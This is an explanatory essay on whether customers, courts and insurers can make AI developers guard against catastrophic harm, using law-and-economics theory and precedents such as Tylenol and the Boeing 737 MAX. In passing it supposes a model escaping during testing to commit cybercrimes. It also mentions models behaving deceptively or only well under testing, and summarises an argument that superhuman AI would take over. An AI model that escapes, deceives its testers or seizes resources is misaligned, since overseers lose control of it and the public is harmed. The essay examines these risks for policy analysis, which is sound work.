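# Why market feedback and liability may fail to discipline catastrophic AI risk

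## How are markets, courts and insurers supposed to make companies careful?

Companies that can hurt people face several pressures to be careful besides government regulation. When a company's product does harm, the company may lose customers, investors, staff or its reputation (market feedback). The people harmed may sue, because tort law requires those who harm others to pay for the damage (tort liability). An insurer that covers these payments also has a reason to want fewer of them.

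Some people expect the same pressures to make AI developers careful. Pessimists reply that the pressures will fail where the harm is catastrophic, meaning that one event or a linked series of events kills many people or causes at least hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. Judging that dispute requires some idea of how the pressures work when nothing interferes with them. The standard account comes from law and economics, a field that studies how legal rules affect incentives. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of that account.

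### Customers and investors

Buyers bear a product's risk of injury as well as its price, so those who understand both will pay extra for safety. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and spares its user $100 in expected accident losses. Informed buyers will pay the extra $25, so the manufacturer fits the guard without a court having to intervene.

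Customers can also punish companies by buying less. After seven people died in 1982 from contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, its market share fell from 35% to 5%, and new packaging and a large coupon campaign brought it back only to 24%. The juice maker Odwalla lost 90% of its sales in 1996 when contaminated juice killed one person and sickened sixty. Audi's yearly American sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to under 23,000 in 1988 because of reports that the cars accelerated on their own, which a US study later attributed to driver error. Customers therefore respond to the risk they perceive, which may be greater than the actual risk or much smaller.

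Buyers also need to know about the particular seller. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, imagines diners who know the average risk of food poisoning at restaurants but cannot tell one kitchen from another. A restaurant that spent more on hygiene could not charge more for its meals, because diners would not notice the difference. So no restaurant spends more, and the average risk stays high even though diners know it. Polinsky and Shavell add that buyers react weakly to harms that are small, rare, hard to trace, slow to appear or concealed. A catastrophe would be rare, and although it would hardly go unnoticed, a careful company and a careless one could look much the same from outside until it happened.

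All of this assumes that the person who gets hurt is the buyer. When an oil spill ruins a fishery, or a chemical plant explodes next to people's homes, the victims are not customers, so they can't respond by buying elsewhere. Economists call a cost that falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers an externality. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that market forces do not penalise the firm for such harm, which makes the case for holding firms liable to strangers stronger than the case for holding them liable to customers. Their claim about market forces is perhaps slightly too strong, since some people do boycott a company, or resign from it, over what it does to others. But customers have less reason to leave than if they were harmed themselves, because petrol from a refinery that poisons its neighbours still works as well as any other.

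Shareholders who care only about returns mostly pass on pressure that starts elsewhere. They sell when expected profits fall, but if neither customers nor courts penalize a company for the harm it causes, there is little reason for its profits to fall.

It matters a great deal, then, whether an accident injures the company's own customers (a product accident) or people who had no dealings with the company (a third-party accident). AI could cause both, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives an example of each. In the product accident, an AI coding tool puts a bug into a customer's core platform and causes widespread shutdowns. In the third-party accident, a model that is still in testing, and so may not have any customers yet, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

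### Courts

Tort liability is supposed to fill this gap by making the company pay for the outsiders' losses. Courts use two main rules to decide when it must pay. Under negligence, the company pays for the harm it caused only if it failed to take reasonable care, in which case it pays for all of that harm. Under strict liability, it pays whether or not it took reasonable care.

The best-known test of reasonable care came from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944, a deckhand and a harbourmaster from a tug badly readjusted the mooring lines on a row of barges in New York. The row broke loose, and one barge, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the Anna C afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. Nobody was on board to notice the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

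In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, made fault depend on three quantities: the probability *P* that a barge breaks away, the size *L* of the injury if it does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who skips the precautions is liable if *B* is less than *P* times *L*. Hand put no numbers into the formula, and he applied it to the conduct of the victim, the owner of a sunken barge called the Anna C. He held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours and so had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

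Suppose a company runs a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that would cost outsiders $10 billion, and a precaution costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. Expected harm (the probability times the size) is $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. The precaution prevents $50 million of expected harm for $20 million, so under the formula a company that goes without it is negligent. The table shows the company's own expected annual costs, in millions of dollars, if it can afford to pay for the accident.

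| | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| With the precaution | 20 | 20 | 70 |

With no liability the company saves $20 million by doing nothing. Either liability rule reverses the choice.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that the result is general. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident would cause. Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x + p(x)h*, is as small as possible. The spending that achieves this is efficient care, and beyond it another dollar of precaution prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. A strictly liable company pays for both the care and the harm, so it minimizes its own costs by choosing efficient care. Under negligence, the court requires that same level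 of care. A company must pay for the full harm of an accident if it spent less than the standard, and spending more than the standard gains it nothing.

Efficient care still leaves some risk. If a second precaution, also costing $20 million, would cut the chance of harm from 1 in 200 to 1 in 250, it would reduce expected harm by only $10 million. Neither rule would lead the company to buy it, and by the theory's standard the company is right not to.

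Negligence and strict liability differ in whether a careful company pays for the $50 million of expected harm that remains after it takes the first precaution. Suppose the activity is worth $60 million a year to the company and its customers, before counting safety or accidents. The $20 million precaution and the $50 million of remaining harm total $70 million, so the activity leaves the world $10 million a year worse off. Under negligence, a careful company doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it carries on. Under strict liability, it would bear the full $70 million, which exceeds the benefits, and it would stop.

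Shavell's 1980 article uses taxis as an example. Under negligence, taxi drivers who take due care owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit. Fares are therefore too low, so people take too many taxis and there are too many accidents. Strict liability puts the cost of the injuries into the fare. Both rules produce the right level of care, but only strict liability also produces the right level of activity, at least where the victims can do nothing to protect themselves.

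Strict liability also requires less of a court, which only has to measure the harm. To find negligence, a court must also determine what level of care would have been efficient and what the company did. The negligence standard therefore leaves out precautions the court can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, an example Shavell gives. An AI developer's care consists partly of internal research and testing, and a court would probably miss a fair amount of that too.

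Negligence is nevertheless the dominant rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. Shavell (2018) notes that before imposing strict liability, a US court has to find that the activity is highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and also that it is uncommon. He considers the second requirement a serious mistake because it exempts every dangerous activity that is widespread.

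### Insurers

A chief executive can easily ignore a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an accident. One who stays for five years has about a 95% chance of leaving before it happens, and saves $100 million in the meantime by skipping the precaution. Insurance, as Trout describes it, replaces a large, uncertain future cost with a small, certain one. The company pays a premium every year, and the insurer takes over the loss if an accident happens. An insurer that set its premium at exactly the expected loss (real ones add their costs and a profit) would charge $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. The executive could then cut this year's premium by $50 million by spending $20 million on the precaution.

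That works only if the insurer can see whether the company has taken the precaution. Shavell shows that if it can, even a fully insured company chooses efficient care. If it cannot, spending the $20 million does not lower the company's premium. As the American judge Frank Easterbrook put it, "when someone else pays the tab, the insured will take additional risks". This weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard.

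Insurers' usual remedy is to leave part of the loss with the policyholder. In the example, the company would have to keep at least $4 billion of the $10 billion loss for a cut of half a percentage point in the yearly chance to be worth $20 million to it. A company that could comfortably absorb $4 billion might see little reason to buy insurance.

Better information is the more promising remedy. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can reduce moral hazard, and sometimes regulate conduct better than governments do. Once a policyholder has paid the premium, the insurer saves money on every loss that doesn't happen. A shorter version for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how insurers try to prevent losses. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect how landfills are built. Car insurers often take 20% off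 the premium for a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car, and they pay for an institute that crash-tests new models. Insurers can also refuse a claim if the policyholder misrepresented something important on the application.

The record is mixed, though. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks and so has some stake in the question, also reports cases in which insurers underpriced a risk to win market share, or encouraged policyholders to meet formal requirements instead of becoming safer. He adds that if liability worked perfectly, companies would already be taking efficient care, and insurance could at best leave their level of care unchanged. Insurers can make companies more careful only where incentives are already flawed, for instance because managers are overconfident or because the company could not pay the full damages. Even then, the insurers' efforts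 have to outweigh the moral hazard that their coverage creates.

A liability insurer prices the damages that an AI company might have to pay, so it has no reason to charge for harm that no court would make the company pay for. Liability insurance can strengthen tort law's incentive to be careful and make it take effect sooner, but it can do little about harms that tort law does not reach.

### What all three take for granted

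Customers, courts and insurers are supposed to make companies careful in different ways, but all three depend on the same four assumptions. The dispute about catastrophic AI risk is largely about whether these assumptions hold.

1. Somebody can trace the harm to its cause. Customers cannot desert a seller they do not know to be responsible. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the loss is above 50%, so a company that expects always to fall below that line, as Shavell points out, gets no incentive from liability to reduce the risk.
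2. The payer can pay. The $10 billion in the example fully deters only a company that has $10 billion to lose, and a policy is worth no more than the insurer's ability to honour it. Lost sales, likewise, cannot cost a company more than it is worth.
3. Someone survives to claim. A tort case needs a plaintiff, and market feedback needs customers who are still around to go elsewhere. Money also has limits as a remedy for those who do survive. Shavell concedes in a footnote that one attraction of strict liability, that it makes customers' misjudgement of a risk harmless, disappears for losses such as death that no payment can make good.
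4. Later decisions can respond. Customers switch after an accident, insurers raise their premiums, and judges and engineers improve their estimates of Hand's *P* by looking at accidents that have already happened. Each of these corrections needs an earlier accident that left people able to act on what they learned.

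## Which pessimist arguments depend on AI being new?

Most of the pessimists' reasons for expecting markets and courts to fail don't depend on AI being new. They would apply just as well to an old industry that could do the same damage. Optimists can point to nineteenth-century steamboats and mines and early twentieth-century aeroplanes, which were all far more dangerous than they needed to be and became much safer. Pessimists do sometimes reply that AI is too new for that history to be a guide.

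### The argument from precedent

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the optimists' argument most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The two computer scientists call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control and expect it to change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

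Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competitors have often cut corners on safety to keep up with one another, and they list the American garment, meatpacking and steamboat industries, along with mining and aviation, as examples. Companies did this because other people bore the costs, and because customers and workers could not easily tell a safe company from a dangerous one. The races to the bottom stopped once regulation made the companies bear the costs. "Regulation" here includes liability as well as inspections, standards and labels, so courts helped stop the races too.

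Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, had the best safety results of the companies they compared and also did best commercially. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse safety results. It lost its licence and fell behind, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on it. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber eventually had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the companies' attitudes to safety helped cause these outcomes. But three companies are a small sample, and a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so the example is weak evidence about how customers respond to safety.

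The argument also depends on timing. Organisations tend to give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important. Similarly, self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of road testing could be only somewhat more ambitious than the last. If AI develops like this, customers, courts and insurers will be able to react to many small failures before companies are in a position to have an enormous one.

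*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from saying that AI's effects will arrive gradually to saying that AI is continuous with past technologies, since the effects might be gradual only at first. This is a good objection to calling AI "normal", but the safety argument doesn't depend on that label. It works even if AI is unlike electricity in many ways, as long as small failures come first and people respond to them.

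Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the pattern has exceptions. Social media companies arguably neglected safety, market forces did not stop them, and regulators were slow to act. A car crash is fairly easy to blame on the car, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm a recommendation algorithm does. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider a company so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort, because "it might take down civilization with it". Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. Even these optimists don't expect customers or courts to discipline such a company, and they want to prevent any company from becoming that powerful.

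### How much regulation do the optimists still want?

Narayanan and Kapoor favour safety rules for each sector, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and more public money for research on risks. They would also strengthen defences at the point where an attack does its damage, for instance by improving filters for fraudulent emails and the screening of materials someone could use to make a bioweapon. They call this approach resilience.

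They oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean any attempt to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. This would include requiring licences to build powerful models and banning open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few companies, so that a single flaw could affect everybody at once. In a 2026 follow-up for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they warn that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience may be forced into nonproliferation anyway. As a review in the legal journal Jotwell points out, their argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

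In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) argues that tort liability is reasonably well suited to the harms that businesses and individuals will cause by using AI. He likes that judges can adapt the law to harms as they appear, and he thinks existing law is probably adequate for robots and self-driving cars too. But he thinks frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, may require "qualitatively different" governance from the big technologies of the past fifty years. Its developers intend it to match or exceed human intellect, anyone who has a copy can make more, and researchers do not fully understand how it works. It also changes fast, and Ball estimates that any given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year.

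Even so, Ball relies on precedent to decide who should pay when a customer misuses AI. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A power company may be liable if its neglected lines start a fire, but nobody would sue it because a customer used electricity to commit a crime. Ball thinks AI will be the same kind of platform, with an even wider range of uses. He imagines a world of ape-like humans where one finds a spring whose water gives drinkers full human intelligence, and starts selling the water. If the seller had to pay for everything customers then did with their intelligence, the business would not last long.

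Ball would protect developers from tort claims over misuse by others, in exchange for oversight. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could opt in to yearly audits by one of these bodies. The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission found that a private body had been negligent, it could revoke that body's licence, and all the developers it had certified would lose their protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier. A developer would stay liable for its own conduct, for instance if a model escaped during internal testing and defrauded strangers.

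Under Ball's proposal, a certified developer would owe nothing in tort if a customer used its model to cause a catastrophe. This would remove much of the pressure that courts put on developers to prevent catastrophic misuse, and safety would depend on whether the certifier had done its job. Ball does suggest a variant in which full protection stops at some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. He accepts that developers should bear the costs they impose on outsiders "to at least some meaningful extent", but he doesn't trust tort law to determine that extent.

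### The pessimists' reply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argues in *Existential Risks* that societies learned to deal with past dangers by trial and error, as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents such as those at Bhopal and Chernobyl happened over and over. They can't learn this way from an existential loss (human extinction, or a collapse from which civilisation could not recover), because they would not get a second try. So people can't assume that institutions which grew out of earlier disasters will work for this one. People may also struggle to take seriously a danger they have never seen happen.

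Bostrom adds that the market may provide too little protection against extinction, because that protection benefits everybody, including people who paid nothing towards it.

Very little of Bostrom's argument is about AI. A badly programmed superintelligence is one item on his list of possible disasters, alongside nuclear war and engineered viruses. He dates the first man-made existential risk to the first atomic bomb test, when some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody could be sure beforehand. He was still worried about nuclear arsenals in 2002, more than half a century after the test.

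*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is about AI in particular. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs. An outline on Kris Yotam's wiki gives the main steps of their argument. Training can make AI systems competent at almost everything. Systems that pursue goals perform better, so training favours them, but developers cannot choose the goals, which will almost certainly not match human values. A system generally more capable than people would beat them, just as the chess program Stockfish beats any human player. It would also seek resources that people need to survive, so humanity would die out.

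Almost every step is disputed. In his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) considers the case unproven. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison with chess because they expect that in most areas AI will not do much better than people using AI.

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superhuman AI would be catastrophic, that doesn't explain why companies would build it. Companies have a reason not to, since a company that kills everyone also kills its customers, shareholders and staff. Yet AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025) points out that companies keep trying to build it even though leading figures in the industry have expressed concern about extinction. To explain this, a pessimist needs further claims about why the usual pressures fail.

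### Six claims and one test

Pessimists make six such claims, often several at a time.

1. The company bears only part of the harm, because most of the victims are outsiders.
2. The harm exceeds everything the company owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.
3. No insurer will cover the loss at a price that the company would be willing to pay.
4. There is no second try after the worst losses.
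5. There is no record of past losses from which to estimate future ones.
6. The product changes quickly and may hide its own defects.

We can test whether each of these arguments depends on AI being new by replacing AI with a century-old industry that has the same possible losses. If the argument still holds, it does not depend on novelty. None of the writers above uses this test, but it separates claims that they tend to treat as one.

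Suppose companies have been breeding dangerous viruses for research since the 1920s, using methods that have hardly changed. Most escapes make a few laboratory workers ill, but a bad one could cost outsiders a trillion dollars, and the worst could kill everyone.

The argument that a company bears only part of the harm it causes doesn't depend on AI being new. Suppose a better air filter costs $20 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm, but the company would bear only 1% of that harm. The filter would save the company $5 million, so it has no financial reason to buy one. This is as true in the company's hundredth year as in its first. Extinction is slightly different because the managers would die too, which gives them a personal reason to avoid it. But a manager who thinks only of his own life and fortune still ignores the harm to about eight billion other people.

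The argument from insolvency doesn't depend on AI being new either. A laboratory with $10 billion cannot pay for a trillion-dollar epidemic, however long it has been in business. Older companies may have had more time to accumulate wealth, but their age matters only because of that wealth.

The argument that insurers will refuse to cover catastrophic AI risk depends on AI being new if they refuse because, without a loss record, they cannot tell how likely the loss is. That could well change with time. But insurers may also refuse because the loss is too large for them, or because it may strike so many policyholders at once (a correlated loss) that the premiums of the unharmed cannot pay for the rest. Neither of these problems goes away as an industry ages.

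The argument that extinction allows no second try does not depend on AI being new. If a virus killed everyone, no one would be left to learn from it, even if the industry were a hundred years old. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, but they would dispute whether AI developers could reach such a loss without first having smaller failures that revealed the danger.

The argument from the missing loss record does depend on AI being new, at least for ordinary accidents. A century of virus research would produce a long list of escapes from which insurers and judges could estimate the risk. AI has no such list because it is young, and it will acquire one as accidents happen. A longer record helps much less in estimating the risk of very rare accidents. If a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, an industry has about a 90% chance of getting through its first century without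 one, and its record would then look just like that of an industry that could never cause a catastrophe.

The claim about a changing and possibly deceptive product depends only partly on AI being new. Many technologies change quickly when they are young and more slowly later, and if AI does the same, the part about change will stop being true. But if AI kept changing at the rate Ball describes, we would learn little about this year's models from accidents ten years ago, no matter how old the industry was.

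Hidden defects are not new. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust while the test was running. Volkswagen's engineers put that software there on purpose, whereas an AI system might behave well only under testing without its developer intending it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard it as an engineering problem, which suggests that it will shrink as the engineering improves. Ball thinks researchers will probably never fully solve the problem of understanding and controlling these systems. If he is right, some of the difficulty is permanent and does not depend on AI being new, but nobody knows yet how much.

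Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on superhuman AI being unusual, not on it being new, although their publisher describes it as "truly new under the sun". If people had been building superhuman AI for a century and it still had goals that nobody had chosen, it would be as dangerous as they fear. The comparison with a virus laboratory works only if we grant that AI could cause losses on this scale, which is a separate question. Similarly, the claim about insolvency would be false if AI developers turned out to be rich enough to pay for the accidents they cause, but it still wouldn't depend on AI being new.

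### Can pessimists choose their precedents?

Most of the pessimists' case therefore still holds after the substitution, which makes it harder to dismiss. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can still believe that its developers will neglect harms they don't have to pay for.

But claims that apply to old industries can also be challenged with evidence from those industries. Suppose a pessimist argues that AI developers will neglect harm to outsiders, and cites oil spills to show that companies behave this way. An optimist might reply that oil companies spilled less once the law made them pay. The pessimist can dispute the facts or point to a relevant difference between the two industries, but he can't say that AI is too new for any precedent to apply, because that would rule out his own example too.

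A pessimist might try to argue without examples. The air filter calculation mentions no real company, and it shows that a company that minimises its own costs will not buy the filter. But we think real companies behave roughly this way mainly because we have observed them. If none of that experience applies to AI developers, the calculation doesn't apply to them either.

A better answer is for the pessimist to use precedents as evidence about incentives but not about outcomes. Steamboat owners skimped on safety because other people bore much of the loss from an explosion. This is evidence of how companies treat other people's losses, and it applies to AI companies because they also have managers, budgets and competitors. Steamboats later became safe, but only after many explosions, each of which left people alive who could learn from it and change the law. An AI system that killed everyone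 would leave nobody to do this, so the pessimist need not expect AI to become safe in the same way.

This answer seems right for existential losses, but it is much weaker for other catastrophes. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would leave almost everyone alive, including the judges, legislators and underwriters who would have to respond to it. The outcomes in earlier industries, including the encouraging ones, are therefore relevant to losses like that. Pessimists often apply the same argument to billion-dollar accidents and to extinction, but this one does not cover both.

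Pessimists also cannot cite only the precedents about incentives that suit them. If steamboats count, so do Tylenol, whose sales collapsed after the poisonings, and Waymo, which seems to have gained from being careful. Pessimists need to explain why the pressure worked in those cases and failed in others, and give evidence that an AI catastrophe would be more like the failures. Narayanan and Kapoor offer part of the explanation by contrasting car crashes with social media and arguing that companies suffer for harm that people can easily trace to them.

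Outcomes can also be evidence about incentives. If mines became safer when the law changed, that is evidence of how strongly mine owners respond to costs. Lawmakers also sometimes act before there has been a disaster in the industry concerned. Narayanan and Kapoor credit American policymakers with foresight about self-driving cars, which regulators were overseeing while the technology was still under development. But those regulators could draw on a century of experience with ordinary cars, and it is not obvious what comparable experience they would have for an AI system that nobody could switch off.

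Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there is "no useful reference class" of similar past events. They aim this at people who claim that the probability is high, but it applies equally to optimists who infer from the history of steamboats and aeroplanes that it is low. Anyone able to look back at past technologies will find that none of them wiped out humanity, whether the odds of survival were good or terrible.

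## Why have markets and lawsuits made ordinary products safer?

Anyone who expects markets to fail to discipline AI companies has to explain why they seem to have disciplined other companies. Since the 1980s, economists have looked for this discipline mainly in share prices. If a company's shares drop when its product fails, the size of the drop roughly indicates how much investors expect the failure to cost the company.

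### Do recalls hurt shareholders?

Suppose a carmaker worth $10 billion announces a recall, and its shares fall 3% on a day when the whole market falls 1%. If the shares normally move in line with the market, the recall accounts for the other 2%, or $200 million. That sum reflects the cost of the repairs and of the lawsuits, fines and lost sales that investors expect. Economists call this kind of calculation an event study.

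Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied drug and car recalls, including 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981. They estimated that a company's market value fell by about twelve times the direct costs of the recall, such as repairing or destroying the defective products. This suggests that most of the penalty came from damage to the company's reputation. They also found that competitors lost value, which somewhat weakens the incentive to be careful, because a careful company gains less if investors punish it for a rival's carelessness.

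The result for cars has not held up well. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence that the announcements significantly affected share prices. NERA, an economic consultancy, got a similar result for the toymaker Mattel, which recalled Chinese-made toys several times in 2007. The press covered the recalls heavily, but their effect on Mattel's market value was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

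A small fall in the share price after a recall means that the figure of twelve isn't a reliable general rule. It doesn't prove that the recall was cheap, since investors who already expected some recalls would have priced them in. A car recall usually ends in a free repair, and buyers may not think much worse of the manufacturer for it.

Share prices are also only indirect evidence about safety. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert) examines accidents directly, using records of 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011. Larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable. This suggests that carmakers learn from their failures. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because a more normal year tends to follow an unusually bad one.

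### Do airlines and aircraft makers pay for crashes?

The evidence from aviation is stronger. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated crashes that were the airline's fault from crashes that were not, and found that shares fell significantly only when the airline was at fault. They attributed part of the loss to higher insurance premiums and the rest to the airline's damaged reputation. This roughly matches the theory's prediction, but it requires investors to work out who was to blame. Flight recorders and professional crash investigators make that easier in aviation than in most industries.

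Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that when a fatal crash raised doubts about an aircraft's structure, its manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million in market value. Chalk concluded that lawsuits and regulators could not account for the whole loss, so market forces must have caused some of it.

Still, a penalty can be too small. If such a crash killed 100 people, $21.3 million would come to $213,000 per death, less than society would usually spend to save a life. Insurers would also pay compensation, but their payments would not show up in the manufacturer's share price.

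In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein also found that airline shares moved sharply after accidents, but they denied that this gave airlines a direct reason to improve safety. They thought the shares moved because investors use them as short-term investments. If the price soon recovers, an owner who keeps the shares loses little, and managers can wait for the bad news to pass.

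### What did the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing?

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. One faulty sensor had caused new flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing's share price dipped but reached a record high by the beginning of March 2019. Days later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing another 157 people.

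Regulators around the world then grounded the model, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing made its first annual loss in more than two decades, its chief executive lost his job, and its direct costs came to around $20 billion. In January 2021 it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge that it had deceived regulators about the software. Of this, $1.77 billion was for airlines, $500 million was for the families of the dead, and $243.6 million was a fine.

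Twenty billion dollars is about $58 million for each person killed, so this penalty was hardly too small. Although the penalty comes after the deaths, liability and market feedback are supposed to prevent accidents by making companies expect it. If Boeing's managers had expected to lose $20 billion, they would have had good reason to spend a few million on a second sensor reading. They presumably knew that a crash would be expensive, but they seem to have misjudged how likely one was, and a larger penalty does little to correct that mistake.

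Investors did not correct the problem either. The first crash was the kind of warning that is supposed to make later accidents less likely. Investors had about four months after it to conclude that the plane was unsafe, but near the end of that time they valued Boeing more highly than ever.

Customers also had limited power. Passengers choose flights rather than aircraft manufacturers, and an airline that wanted a similar plane from Airbus, Boeing's only large rival, would have had to wait years. Much of the cost to Boeing came from regulators grounding its plane. The case shows that a company can pay heavily for a fatal design, but it is not good evidence that customers would have made it pay without a regulator.

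### Does product liability add anything?

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that for many widely sold products, lawsuits by injured customers may add little to safety, because customers, investors and regulators already punish companies for dangerous products. They cite studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, which found little evidence that more liability had made the products safer. Liability also compensates victims, but many of them have insurance that covers at least part of their losses, and transferring a dollar to a victim through the courts costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average.

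Polinsky and Shavell grant that liability can help buyers who underestimate a risk, because it raises the price of dangerous products and people then buy fewer of them. But the price also has to cover legal expenses, so it may rise high enough to deter people from buying products that are worth having.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), the law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that a few studies finding no visible effect from liability do not show that it has none, and that markets and regulators both leave gaps for courts to fill. They also objected to judging the law only by its effect on accidents and costs. In their view, someone injured by a defective product has a right to hold the manufacturer to account, even if an insurer has already paid the hospital bill.

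Each side is partly right about deterrence, and which one is right about a given product depends on how much its buyers know and what else they can buy. Trout reviews economic models that support this. The less buyers know about a product's safety, the further companies fall short of efficient care, and the more liability can help. When buyers can easily switch between similar products, companies may compete on safety and can even spend more on it than it is worth. When buyers have few alternatives, companies tend to spend too little on safety.

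Liability can encourage innovation, although its opponents often say it does the opposite. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore used data on American manufacturers and found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. A plausible explanation is that companies design safer products when the threat of liability is moderate, but give products up when it is extreme.

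All of this concerns companies' own customers. Polinsky and Shavell do not extend their doubts about liability to cases where outsiders get hurt.

### Where is market discipline weakest?

Trout sorts accidents by who gets hurt and by how large and frequent the harm is. He counts an accident as large if it costs more than $100 million. The table gives his examples, with the AI examples in the second half of each cell.

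| | Victims are customers | Victims are outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A power tool without a safety feature injures its user. / A user follows a model's bad advice and comes to minor harm. | A waste plant regularly leaks a little toxin. / A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work. |
| **Large and rare** | A manufacturing defect causes a fatal plane crash. / A bug from an AI coding tool shuts down a major platform. | A nuclear reactor melts down, or an oil rig has a major spill. / A model escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. |

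Market discipline is strongest in the top left cell and weakest in the bottom right, partly because customers gain little from precautions that protect outsiders. If an AI company spent $200 million making sure that its model could not escape during testing, its customers would see little benefit.

Rare accidents also give managers little practice. A company that leaks a little toxin every month, by contrast, hears from its neighbours and inspectors all the time. Trout cites psychological research suggesting that people often treat a very small probability as zero, and think a disaster less likely if they can't easily recall one. Older companies tend to handle such risks better when their industry has already had a catastrophe.

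Competition can further discourage spending on safety. Safety research costs a lot before it yields anything, and rivals may then copy the results, so each company has a reason to leave the work to others. Trout also discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company may go bankrupt either from an accident or from poor profits. If it fears an accident more, it may take more care than is efficient. If it fears poor profits more, it neglects safety, because spending on safety makes that kind of bankruptcy more likely. A start-up that is quickly spending its investors' money to keep up with rivals is probably in the second position.

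Companies may also expect the government to rescue them, or their victims, after a disaster. Governments find it hard to promise convincingly that they won't.

Trout works for an AI insurer, which stands to benefit from his conclusion that insurers could do the most good in the bottom right cell. But the claim that markets do the least there doesn't depend on his view of insurers, since Polinsky and Shavell reach much the same conclusion about harm to outsiders.

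### Which kind of accident are the chatbot suits about?

Many of the best-known injury suits against AI companies belong in the top left cell. "Small" there refers to how many people each accident harms, not how severely it harms them. Several of these suits are about the deaths of children.

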